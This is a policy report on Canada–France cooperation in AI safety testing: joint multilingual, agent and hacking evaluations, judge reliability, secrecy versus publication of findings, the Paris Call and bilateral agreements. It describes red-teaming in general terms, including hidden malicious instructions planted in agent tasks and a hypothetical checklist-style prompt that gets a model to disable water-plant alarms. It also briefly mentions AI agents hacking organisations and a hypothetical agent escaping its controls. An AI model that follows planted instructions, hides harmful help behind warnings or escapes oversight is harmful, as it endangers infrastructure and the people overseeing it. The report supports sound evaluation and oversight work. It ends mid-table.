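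Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the larger, closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller, open-weight model passed 23%. These rates are much lower than those in the second exercise, which used different models and tasks.

France again handled French. The larger model passed 51% of the tasks in French and 60% in English, while the smaller one passed 35% in French and 24% in English. The French team looked for kinds of request that a model would refuse in one language but accept in the other, and found no pattern.

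France also contributed 13 fraud tasks from a public collection called AgentDojo, and used its own computers to run the whole test on another model. For that run, it rewrote the judge's instructions to remove a request to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew. It also added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, which helps to distinguish a safe agent from an incompetent one.

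In Canada's Farsi tests, both models appeared safer than in English when the user's request was harmless, even if the task contained a hidden malicious instruction. But their tools failed much more often in Farsi, and the models often started something harmful and could not finish it. The Canadian team therefore expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Britain led the cybersecurity part. Together with Australia and the EU AI Office, it tested two open-weight models on 79 fairly easy hacking exercises and 40 at a professional level. With the standard prompt, the models succeeded in about 68% and 57% of attempts at the easier exercises, and about 10% and 8% at the harder ones. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the records of these attempts. France has no recorded role in this part.

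| Joint test | Models | Canada's part | France's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | None recorded | None recorded |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language part | Translated and marked Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu | Translated and marked French; supplied a cybersecurity benchmark |
| Agents, July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model for fraud and leaks; two open-weight models for cybersecurity | Translated and marked Farsi; helped to analyse the hacking attempts | Translated and marked French; supplied 13 tasks; ran the test on another model with a new judge prompt |

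### Who ran the models, and who tested in French

Adan and colleagues recorded what every member did in the three exercises. Canada and Kenya are the only members with no record of running a model in any of them. France ran its own tests in the third exercise. The records may be incomplete, and they don't show whether Canada chose its role or had no alternative.

Marking answers suits a small institute because the work needs skilled speakers and very little computing. Canada's markers also produced some of the most useful observations in both exercises. But a team that only marks answers can't repeat the test when a new model comes out. To run its own evaluations, as its government promised in June 2026, Canada will need practice that the joint tests do not seem to have given it.

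Canada did not help with French in either exercise, although French is one of its two official languages. That made sense if the aim was to cover as many languages as possible, since France was already covering French. But the network tested French only as France's team wrote and judged it, and learned nothing about how the models treat a user in Québec. Very few people marked the answers in most languages in the second exercise, so a second French-speaking team could also have marked the same answers separately to see how often the two teams disagreed.

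### Why two laboratories can get different results

The results depended most on whether people or an automatic judge marked the answers. In the second exercise, Japan compared the two on 400 of one model's answers in Japanese. People found 81 unacceptable (about 20%), but the judge found only 41 (about 10%). Across the languages, many of the unacceptable answers that the judge missed began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

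Judges did worse with agents, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. Japan's team found that people passed one model on 7 of 25 English tasks in which an honest request could go wrong, and a judge passed it on 18. On the English tasks with hidden instructions, the same judge passed the other model on 26%, while people passed it on 66%.

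In the second exercise, four Korean reviewers often gave different marks to the same answer, and some changed their minds when they saw it again. Even so, Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the models' answers.

Translation can change the meaning of a test prompt. One English prompt was a request to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent. A model that helps in Malay and refuses in English may be responding to two different requests.

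**Settings and prompts** matter more for some models than for others. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier hacking exercises fell by 39%, while the other's changed little. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models, apparently by mistake.) Telling the first model to reason step by step lowered its score on those exercises from 67.5% to 62%, although prompts had no significant effect in the full statistical analysis.

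Testers may be running different versions of the same open-weight model. Companies that host such a model sometimes compress it to save money, or limit how much text it can handle, and either change can lower its score.

**Faults in the test** can look like failures by the model. In the easier hacking exercises, a keyword search found signs of a technical fault in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and that mistake caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A laboratory that corrected the name would have recorded a higher score for the same model.

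**Chance and differences in scoring** explain some of the rest. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance can move a score near 50% by about eight points in either direction, so the larger model's nine-point gap between French and English may be due to chance. That model's English score is 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's, perhaps because the teams differed in how they counted answers that nobody could mark.

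### What the members agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the members published a short text on where they agreed about testing and where they did not. The UK AI Security Institute published it as *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and the SGDSN published it in France. The American version, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, describes it as a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, in which software marks the answers.

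The members set out their agreed practices more fully that July, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). Several of them address problems from the joint tests:

- Testers should decide what they want to measure, and why, before they start.
- They should mark every model's answers by the same criteria. They may give each model a different prompt if the aim is to find out the most it can do.
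- They should check an automatic judge against human marks on a sample of answers.
- They should record the model's version, host and settings, run each question several times, and report how uncertain the result is.
- They should try out prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. Otherwise they may end up with a prompt that works only on the questions they practised with.

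The February text left open how to test a complete AI product as well as the model inside it, how much evaluators should disclose, and what to do first when money or time is short. Three institutes have since offered answers in separate posts, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing products, and Canada about disclosure. INESIA advised testers with few resources to identify the decision their result will inform, start with light tests, and run deeper ones only if the light tests find something. Each post gives the institute's own view, and the other members haven't adopted the posts as joint guidance.

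The agreed practices also cover only the simpler kinds of test. The July document leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, the interpretation of results, and most of the problems specific to testing agents. A year after their joint test of agents, the members still had no common guidance devoted to testing agents, though they plan to work on it next.

### Do tests of older models still matter?

The joint tests provide little evidence of how dangerous today's best models are. Most of the models were open-weight, all dated from 2025 or earlier, and several were weak even for the tasks in the test. In English, the agents failed about 30% of harmless tasks for technical reasons, and Seah and colleagues acknowledged that this made it hard to predict how safely more capable agents would behave. Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by October 2026, more than a year after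 the third.

The members wrote in the third report that they wanted to understand the problems of method first and that test results were "not the primary focus". They never claimed to be ranking the newest models. Starting with method is sensible because ministers can't compare two institutes' results without knowing how each one scored the answers. Open-weight models also suit this work, since every institute can run the same version.

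But some lessons about method will go out of date as models improve. Doubling the computing budget in the hacking exercises brought almost no extra successes, partly because one model kept repeating plans that had already failed. A better model might use the extra budget well, and Seah and colleagues warned that too low a limit could then lead testers to underestimate it. The lessons about translation and faulty test files should last longer. Testers need to recheck the judge whenever they change it or the language.

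The members will know whether their methods work on current models only when several institutes test the same model and compare their scores. Not all ten need to take part. Singapore and South Korea have already tested together whether agents can do everyday office tasks without leaking data (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). Their stated reason for the test was that agents in the third joint exercise had mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them (Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute, 2026). Canada and France could run a similar test in French.

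## How findings are published, shared in confidence or withheld

Developers, ministers, partner institutes and the public usually get different versions of the same finding. The Canadian institute and INESIA have a lot of freedom over what goes into each version, within the limits of secrecy laws and their own agreements. In the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, Canada and France agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations, but the text doesn't define "non-sensitive".

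### What the developer learns

Testers might discover that a closed model gives instructions for switching off the alarms at a water-treatment plant if the request looks like a maintenance checklist. Their full record would contain the prompts that worked, the model's answers, the success rate and perhaps technical details that the developer shared in confidence.

Testers should normally report a fault to the developer first, because only the developer can fix it. But they have a reason to withhold some of the prompts that exposed it. If they found 50 such prompts and shared them all, the company could train the model to refuse those 50 without fixing the underlying weakness. They might instead share 20 and keep 30 to test the model again after the repair.

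A developer's say over publication depends on how the institute got access to the model. An agreement might let the company read a draft and ask for trade secrets to be removed, which is reasonable. It might also let the company veto publication, which would again give it control over the evidence about its own product. Outsiders can't tell whether Canada's memorandum gives Cohere either right. A developer has much less influence over tests of an open-weight model.

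### What ministers learn, and what citizens can ask for

In Canada, a finding would go up through ISED to the minister, and officials could also warn the national cybersecurity agency. In France, ANSSI can pass it to the rest of the SGDSN and through it to the prime minister. Officials decide who needs to know and how much detail to include. A minister has time for perhaps a page, so caveats are often cut first. For example, "succeeded in 14 of 40 attempts on a replica" can easily become "can switch off a city's water alarms".

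Either government can classify a finding, and anyone who then passes it on without permission risks prosecution. In France, the SGDSN also oversees the protection of defence secrets.

Citizens can ask for unclassified documents, but both countries' laws have wide exceptions. Under Canada's Access to Information Act, officials must generally withhold trade secrets and anything a foreign government supplied in confidence. They may also withhold material that could harm national defence. French law has similar exceptions for defence secrets, business secrets and the security of government computer systems. A person whose request fails can appeal to an independent commission.

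Under the Canadian law, officials can't use a company's confidentiality to withhold the results of product tests that the government ran itself, unless it ran them for an outside client for a fee. The rule doesn't cover preliminary tests run to develop testing methods. ISED could argue that much of its institute's work falls into that category, since the institute's stated goal is to advance the science of AI safety. That argument would be harder to make about the "transparent evaluations" that the government promised in June 2026.

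### What partner institutes learn

Membership of the international network doesn't oblige an institute to share a finding. The institute and its government decide whether to share it, and sometimes they need someone else's permission. A developer may have given them information in confidence, and governments that exchange secrets usually agree not to pass them on without the sender's consent. If Britain told Canada about the water-alarm fault on those terms, Canada would have to ask Britain before telling France. If Canada and France exchanged a classified finding directly, their agreement on classified information would apply.

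Partners need more detail than ministers do. To repeat a test, a French team would need the model's version, the prompts, the settings and the rules for marking the answers. With only a warning, the team would know that a problem exists but would have to find it again on its own.

### What the public learns

The public usually receives findings last, and the published version may omit the model's name as well as dangerous details. For example, the network published two models' safety scores from its second joint test without revealing which model got which score. INESIA presented work in four areas in December 2026, but ANSSI links to a technical report on only one of them, cybersecurity. It is unclear from ANSSI's account whether the other results are secret or unfinished.

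### Reasons for secrecy

The best reason to withhold a result is that it would help an attacker. Anyone who read the checklist prompt could use it immediately, and attackers who learned only that such a trick exists would know where to look. But secrecy may only delay misuse, because thousands of other people are also looking for ways around the model's safeguards. If an institute keeps a fault secret for a year without getting it fixed, the secrecy doesn't protect anyone from a criminal who finds the fault independently.

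Protecting company secrets is a narrower reason to withhold findings. An institute may learn how a filter works or when a new model will come out, and both would be useful to a rival. Publishing such details would also make developers less willing to give access next time. This reason doesn't cover a bad test score, which may embarrass the company and lose it customers but doesn't show competitors how to build anything.

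An institute may also want to withhold test material so that later results stay accurate. Suppose a model can solve 35% of a set of 40 hacking tasks, and the testers publish ten of the tasks with solutions. If the next version has memorised those ten and is no better at the other 30, its score will rise to about 51%, and the testers will think it has become much more dangerous. Publishing prompts from a test of safeguards can cause the opposite error, because a model that has learned to refuse those prompts will look safer than it is.

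### Reasons for publishing

Outsiders can find and correct mistakes in test results only when the results are published. A wrong file name spoiled one of the network's hacking exercises, and an outsider with the task and the records could have spotted it.

Published results also help people make decisions. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know which one leaks patient data. Voters need some evidence of how their institute spends its money. Routine publication also makes it harder for a minister to withhold a bad result to avoid upsetting a large investor.

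There is a strong case for publishing at least part of most findings, because usually only a small part is dangerous. In the water-alarm example, the dangerous part is the wording of the prompts and the model's answers. The model's name, the success rate and the number of attempts could be published once the developer has had time to act.

### Summaries, delays and shared code

A summary is the simplest compromise, but its readers have to trust whoever wrote it. A partner institute could reduce this problem by reading the full report and stating publicly whether the summary is fair. The Canadian and French institutes could do this for each other if developers and secrecy rules allowed it.

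Delaying publication works well for faults that someone can repair. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, which gives the company a reason to hurry. Delay works less well for open-weight AI models, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. If such a model can help someone make a poison, the finding will still be dangerous to publish after 90 days. An institute should also set the publication date in advance, because a delay without a deadline can become permanent.

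Sharing test code lets other people repeat a method without seeing the original data. PANAME, the privacy-testing library that Lausson describes, lets a company run privacy attacks on its own model without sharing its records. The code could also help real attackers, but researchers had already published the methods, so the release gave them little new. The same reasoning wouldn't justify releasing a set of questions about nerve agents with model answers. For a test like that, an institute could publish the software that runs it and a few harmless sample questions, and withhold the rest.

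### What Canada and France signed in Paris

On 9 November 2026, Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. He brought together representatives of eight countries, international organisations, companies and researchers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined by video.

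The signatories divided the Call into three commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and information sharing. In the version that the Dutch government published, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they "commit" or "agree" to some things but only "recognize" or "acknowledge" others. Even the firm promises carry no penalties or deadlines.

| Subject | Promise | Limits |
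|---|---|---|
| Common framework | To establish one for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks | No body in charge of it |
| Publication | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | No definition of "non-sensitive" |
| Disclosure by developers | To disclose models' abilities, limitations and known risks | No required level of detail |
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
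| Shutdown | Developers will build in ways to shut models down, including during training | Only for operations within their control |
| Incident alerts | To share information, report incidents and give early warnings | A new mechanism is only something to explore |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels | Only for concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

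The promise to publish matters most for the two institutes, because their own governments made it and can carry it out. The repository "could" hold red-teaming protocols, testing tools, risk assessments and stress test results. A standard format would make the results easier to compare, and the network's guidance on what testers should record is already a step towards one. But each signatory can apparently decide what is sensitive, so a government could withhold an awkward result by calling it sensitive, without breaking the Call.

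The developers' weakest commitment is to support outside testing. Besides the condition about proportionality, the support must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that lets nobody test its models before release could argue that this is its existing practice. The developers also didn't specify whether "support" means access to a model without safeguards, access to an ordinary API or a list of documents.

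The shutdown promise is firmer, but it can't apply to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Several signatories, including Mistral, publish model weights. They acknowledged the risk that users will remove safeguards, and that it was important to address this while keeping the benefits of open development.

Another clause in the Call requires "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In France, the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on the developers of advanced models. Canada has no binding standards of this kind, so the clause has little effect there for now.

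### Alerts about serious incidents

The signatories had reason to worry about incidents. In its report on Canada's signature, BetaKit noted that AI agents had recently tried to hack companies and governments, sometimes successfully.

The Call describes rapid alert systems as "essential" and says they should build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. It says it would be useful to agree on how to classify incidents and to share timely information about serious ones, both cyber-attacks and cases in which people lose control of an AI system. It also proposes sharing early signs of serious harm. But it doesn't promise a new alert system, and recognises only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

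An alert system won't work unless officials classify reports by severity. Suppose companies send 1,000 reports a year, of which 20 are serious. If officials correctly raise the alarm for 18 of these and wrongly raise it for a tenth of the other 980, they will send 116 alerts, and only about one in six will be real. The people receiving them will soon ignore them. Clear shared categories would reduce the false alarms and stop one country from filing as "minor" what another calls an emergency.

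Alerts would probably help Canada more than France. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. Canada has no comparable law for AI developers. If an American company's agent escaped its controls and damaged a server in Lyon, the company might be legally required to report it in Europe but not to Ottawa, even if the same agent was running in Toronto.

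A report also has to reach people who can interpret it. A cybersecurity agency will know how to contain a break-in, but it may not know whether the AI agent acted on a user's orders or pursued a goal of its own. Evaluators would have to determine that, so the two institutes would need access to the agent's records soon after an incident.

### The missing word and the changing list

The governments published slightly different texts. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text both give the urgent priorities as transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". ThePrime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits "verification". Otherwise, the Canadian and Dutch texts match word for word in the introduction and the first commitment.

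Verification means checking that companies or governments have done what they promised, for example by inspecting a data centre or repeating a test. It would make the Call something outsiders could rely on, rather than a set of assurances. The word's absence from the Canadian text makes little practical difference, because the versions that include it only list it as a priority and don't create an inspection system. The Canadian text also still promises "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

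The difference may be clerical. Time stamps suggest that the Canadian page went up about an hour before the French one, so Ottawa may have used an earlier draft. Its officials updated the page that evening without adding the word. Canada also shows little sign of being warier of outside checks than France. Its prime minister signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing of advanced models. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France did not sign a call of 21 September, which was probably the same one.

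The list of signatories changed too. The Canadian page names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Dutch list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian page lists ten companies, while the Dutch list has nine and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The Canadian page also names four civil society signatories, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. The Prime Minister of Canada said the Call was still open to new endorsements.

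### Does the Call lack teeth?

The French Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) complained that the Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, also pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. In a country without binding standards, a developer could find that its model gives real help to someone making a virus, disclose this and release the model anyway, without clearly breaking the Call.

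CeSIA had already argued against voluntary texts when it criticised the declaration from the AI summit in India. It expects voluntary principles to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* proposes an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would help set common red lines (things no developer may do) and check that everyone respects them.

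The centre also wants Europe to use the powers it already has. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* says that the European Commission can order corrective measures and impose fines, but that it is unclear whether it will. CeSIA made its case to the Commission's president in an open letter of 9 July, supported by Bengio and others. Bengio also backs the voluntary Call, so he evidently considers it compatible with binding rules.

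In support of the Call, Macron argued that governments, companies and researchers have to act together because AI is advancing very fast and already poses "real risks to our collective security". He said everyone present had committed to evaluate the most advanced models more independently and publicly, share alerts about serious incidents, and make developers take responsibility. His summary is stronger than the Call's text, which makes outside testing depend on what is "appropriate". The signatories also argued that no state or company can manage these risks alone, and that safety is a foundation for wider use of AI.

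Speed is the best argument for a voluntary text. Canada spent more than two years on an AI bill that never became law, and a treaty with inspections would probably take longer. The signatories got leading developers and several governments to accept the same list of tasks in a day. But CeSIA is right that the list gives a reluctant company many ways to avoid the tasks.

The missing signatories weaken the Call more than its wording does. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did sign, so the Call covers some of the most capable American models. But these companies are still subject to the US government, which had asked Anthropic and OpenAI weeks earlier to keep new models from British testers. If it made the same request again, the companies could easily use the condition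 about "existing practices and arrangements" as an excuse to comply.

### After the signing

Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The discussion there would include the United States and China, the two most important absentees, but getting them to agree may mean weakening the text further.

In France, INESIA announced its plans for 2027 four weeks after the Call. Two of them overlap with the Call, which are to follow up the diagnosis of incidents and to cooperate more closely with other institutes on technical work. ANSSI doesn't present either as a result of the Call. The public repository could hold material like the cybersecurity report and PANAME, but work on PANAME began long before the Call, so it isn't follow-up. To keep their promise on publication, the signatories still need a standard format,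 a place to put the findings and agreement on what counts as sensitive.

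## Agreements between Canada and France, compared with Canada's other partnerships

Canada and France agreed in September 2024 to collaborate on testing AI models and making them safe. No agreement between the two institutes appears to be public. Canada has more detailed arrangements with Britain, Australia and South Korea, but few of those arrangements have visibly produced much so far.

### The declaration of September 2024

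Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, and Emmanuel Macron issued the Canada–France Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Ottawa on 26 September 2024. They wanted to coordinate more closely because both countries were about to lead international talks on AI. France would host the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and Canada would chair the G7 in 2025, followed by France in 2026.

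Most of the text published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2024) is about other subjects, such as trade between the two countries' AI companies, access to computing power and the place of the French language in AI. In the three sentences on safety, the leaders promise to "collaborate on the evaluation and safety of AI models", mention the future Canadian institute and France's National Centre for AI evaluation, and write that they "expect these two agencies will work to improve knowledge and understanding" of the safety and evaluation of advanced AI.

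The third sentence doesn't require the two agencies to work together, since each could meet the expectation alone by publishing good research. The promise in the first sentence is firmer, but the two governments made it and could keep it through their ministries without involving the institutes.

INESIA, which France opened in place of the national centre, presumably inherited the centre's part in the declaration.

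### What the leaders left out

In their declaration, Trudeau and Macron named no joint safety project and set no budget or date for one. They didn't mention staff exchanges between the agencies or how the agencies should share and protect data. If a French team wanted to send Ottawa the prompts that had made a model attack a practice network, it couldn't learn from the declaration whom to send them to, or whether the Canadians could publish them or pass them on to Britain.

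The timing explains some of this. Canada's institute opened nearly seven weeks after the declaration, and Canada could not easily commit staff it had not yet hired. But Canada and Britain had agreed on secondments and shared computing in May 2024, when the Canadian institute existed only as a budget item.

In the same declaration, the leaders were also more precise about a joint call for research projects, listing the agencies that would fund it and giving a date, the end of 2024. Officials had already worked out that call and announced it in July, but they apparently had nothing comparable ready on safety.

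### Ten research projects

The research call came out of a joint committee on science, technology and innovation, which the two governments had formalised in April 2023. French funding was to come from the French National Research Agency, and Canadian funding from the three federal research councils and IVADO, a consortium for AI research and training.

In November 2025, the Canadian funders announced C$3,292,500 for ten projects, or about C$330,000 each (IVADO, *Canada-France partnership to support research on artificial intelligence*, 2025). This seems to be the Canadian share only, since the announcement gives no separate figure for the French agency. IVADO promised five of the researchers a further C$20,000 each per year for three years, or C$300,000 in total.

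The call had two themes, generative AI and the safety and security of embedded AI, which runs inside a device such as a car or an insulin pump. Of the five projects that received extra money from IVADO, REGARD is the closest to the institutes' work. Led by Jackie Cheung at McGill University, it focuses on evaluating generative AI in real-world environments. A chatbot that answers exam questions well may do badly with a customer who leaves out details, and an institute needs ways to measure that difference. Another of the five projects uses generative AI to develop treatments for gastrointestinal cancers, but it won't help either government judge whether a model is dangerous.

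IVADO mentioned neither institute in its announcement. The two countries kept the declaration's promise on science, but the call is only loosely connected to the one on safety.

Inria, one of INESIA's four members, also runs a research exchange programme with IVADO in Québec. The programme's first edition was open to Inria's teams and three French AI clusters. The partners then renewed it and opened it to all nine clusters, according to IVADO's *France-Quebec collaborations in AI* (2025). By September, they had chosen six projects for 2026, according to IVADO's *Six projets retenus pour les semestres 2026 d'échanges franco-québécois en IA* (2026).

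In October 2026, Mila (2026) announced closer research cooperation with Inria. CIFAR funds safety research at Mila, so a grant holder there could work with an Inria colleague who tests models for INESIA. Research cooperation often begins with such contacts, but they depend on individuals and wouldn't give either country's safety institute a right to see the other's unpublished results.

### The Paris summit and two G7 presidencies

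Canada agreed to co-chair the Paris summit's working group on global AI governance. In the declaration, the leaders gave fighting disinformation and reducing AI's environmental impact as examples of what they hoped to achieve at the summit. They also wanted to promote the use of French in AI. Trust in AI was one of the summit's five themes, but the leaders didn't mention model testing under it. Canada signed the summit's closing statement, while Britain and the United States declined to.

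The commercial plans in the declaration went ahead. Canada was "Country of the Year" at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair, in 2025, according to Mila's *Canadian AI Going Global*. At the G7 summit Canada hosted that June, the leaders' statement on AI was mostly about helping businesses and governments use it.

France's G7 presidency brought the group's agenda closer to the institutes' work. According to the UK government's *G7 nations agree first ever joint approach to protecting children online*, digital ministers meeting in Paris in May 2026 stressed the importance of staying ahead of cyber-attacks and the development of chemical and biological capabilities. INESIA works on all of these areas.

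The ministers also discussed synthetic content, one of the Canadian institute's main concerns. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection* reports that their declaration referred to France's "Meta-detector", an open-source project to combine several tools for detecting AI-generated material. This would be an obvious subject for a joint Canadian and French test, since a detector trained mainly on voices from France might wrongly flag a recording of someone from Saguenay as fake. But the ministers planned only to continue their discussions and share good practice.

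At the same meeting, Canada and France signed a joint statement on quantum technology. According to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026), it covers research, knowledge exchange, open data and the training of skilled workers. The two governments were evidently willing to sign a bilateral statement on an advanced technology, and an agreement on AI testing would need fairly similar contents.

In June, the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders at Évian to discuss a forum on standards for advanced models. An OpenAI official recalled in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* that Mark Carney had compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The board brings together central banks and financial regulators, and each country has to implement its recommendations itself. A similar body for AI would need people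 who can test models, so it might give the institutes more work, but it would involve many countries, like the Paris Call that followed in November.

### The agreement on classified information

Carney and Macron announced a General Security of Information Agreement in Paris on 12 June 2026. Such agreements set rules for protecting another government's secrets. They normally match up the two countries' classification levels and limit access to people who have clearance and need the information. They usually don't require either side to share anything.

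The agreement is probably not in force yet. Canadian ministers announced that day that Canada had signed it, but Carney's office described what it would do "once in force", and neither government appears to have announced since then that it has taken effect. Canada signed a similar agreement with Spain on 9 September 2025, which took effect about seven months later, on 15 April 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Agreement on the Protection of Classified Information*. At the same pace, the French agreement would take effect in mid-January 2027.

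Once in force, the agreement could probably cover model test results if one of the governments had classified them. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France sign General Security of Information Agreement* (2026) lists AI and cybersecurity among the fields in which the agreement will help the two countries. CFJC Today's *Carney announces new intelligence exchange agreement with France* (2026) quotes a statement in which Carney mentioned the exchange of secrets between "our AI" sectors. If French testers discovered that a model could shut down the ventilation in real road tunnels, and the SGDSN classified the finding, France would have clear rules for sending it to Ottawa.

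The two governments do not seem to have designed the agreement with that in mind. They mentioned neither institute when they announced it, and they mostly promoted it as a way to increase trade in defence equipment. Canada's procurement department negotiates such agreements with the foreign and defence ministries. ISED has no stated role, and its staff would need security clearance and a secure place to read whatever France sent.

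Much of what testers want to share is confidential but not classified, such as a developer's trade secrets, a draft score or 40 unpublished hacking tasks. The agreement on classified information wouldn't normally protect this material. The institutes could protect it with an ordinary confidentiality clause, like the one Canada already has with Australia.

### No public agreement between the two institutes

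No memorandum or other direct agreement between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and INESIA appears to be public in English or French. The Canadian institute's web page links to Canada's memorandum with Australia but to no agreement with France. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the page doesn't link to the 2024 partnership with Britain either. INESIA's plans for 2027 mention the international network but not Canada.

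Both institutes contributed to two of the network's joint tests, and their staff may be in regular contact. They may also have an unpublished agreement. But outsiders have no text they can use to check whether the cooperation promised in 2024 is happening.

### Britain and the promise of staff exchanges

Canada's oldest partnership between institutes is with Britain. The two governments announced it on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul statement. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), they promised to share expertise on testing, choose priorities for joint research, "put measures in place" for secondments, and share computing resources.

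The most specific promise was that the British institute would share its computing allocation with the Canadian institute for their joint work. The allocation was on the AI Research Resource, Britain's national computing facility for AI research, to which the British institute had priority access. For a small institute, this could be worth more than a grant, because very large open-weight models are expensive to run.

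The two countries also planned a research programme with the US institute on "systemic AI safety", which means protecting the parts of society that use AI as well as the AI itself. They agreed to work towards a memorandum of understanding.

Canada and Britain renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. In the new text, published by the Cabinet Office, they promise regular exchanges on the abilities of advanced models, emerging risks and methods of evaluation. They also plan to share more information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, and France is not a member. Alliance members have exchanged secrets for decades, so the Canadian and British institutes don't need a new security agreement to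 discuss a classified result.

Other parts of the renewed partnership are weaker than in the original. In 2024 the governments said they would put measures in place for staff exchanges, but more than two years later they were still "exploring" them. Probably few people, if any, have moved between the institutes under the partnership. The governments no longer mention shared computing or the memorandum they had planned. They may have dropped the idea of a memorandum or decided they could manage without one.

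### A million dollars for the Alignment Project

In 2025 Canada pledged C$1 million to the Alignment Project, the British institute's fund for alignment research. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that the money was to come from the Canadian institute through CIFAR. The project's other partners include Amazon Web Services and the Safe AI Fund, a venture capital firm.

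The partners committed C$29 million in total, about 3% of it from Canada. Researchers can apply for grants, computing resources and venture capital. Yoshua Bengio joined the project's advisory board.

This pledge specifies an amount and a purpose, unlike most of Canada's agreements with other countries on AI safety. It is much smaller than the C$3.3 million for research with France, but it connects the institutes directly and pays only for work on alignment. The French call was open to many kinds of AI research and didn't go through the institutes. Still, a small contributor to a large fund can't expect much influence over which projects the fund supports.

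### Australia and South Korea

The memorandum with Australia, published on 5 March 2026, is the most detailed of these texts. The two countries' industry departments signed it, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced that they would cooperate through their AI safety institutes, although Australia had not yet opened its own. An ISED colleague signed on behalf of Alexandra Dostal, who is both the Canadian institute's executive director and the department's senior official for strategic policy.

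Under the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), cooperation between the two departments may include exchanging information about risks, tools and evaluations, studying synthetic content together, and developing methods for testing AI systems. It may also include helping people move between the institutes, and between non-governmental organisations in the two countries.

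The rest of the memorandum covers the practical questions that Trudeau and Macron left open. Each side had 30 days from the last signature to name the officials in charge, and the two sides had 180 days to write a joint work plan, which they don't have to publish. If the last signature came no later than the date the memorandum was published, the plan was due by the start of September 2026.

Each side must treat what it receives as confidential and try to give reasonable notice before disclosing it. Exceptions include information that is already public or that the recipient developed independently. The memorandum doesn't authorise the exchange of classified information, though Canada and Australia can use Five Eyes channels for that. Each country must also tell the other in advance, as appropriate, about announcements on their joint work.

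The memorandum between Canada and Australia does not require either country to spend extra money, no court can settle a dispute about it, and either country can leave with six months' notice. If Australia missed the deadline for the work plan, Canada could complain but could not enforce the deadline.

The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed their own memorandum in July 2026. They agreed to exchange information, support compatible standards for evaluating advanced AI, hold regular consultations and "explore opportunities" to develop testing tools (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026). Myuhng-Joo Kim, who directs the Korean institute, described it as a "sherpa" and not a regulator.

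The announcement's list of information to exchange ("AI technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations") matches the one in the Australian memorandum word for word. ISED therefore probably works from a standard text, which it could adapt for France.

### The agreements compared

The entries for South Korea come from the public announcement, so the memorandum itself may cover more.

| | France, 2024 | Britain, 2024 | Britain, 2026 | Australia, 2026 | South Korea, 2026 |
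|---|---|---|---|---|---|
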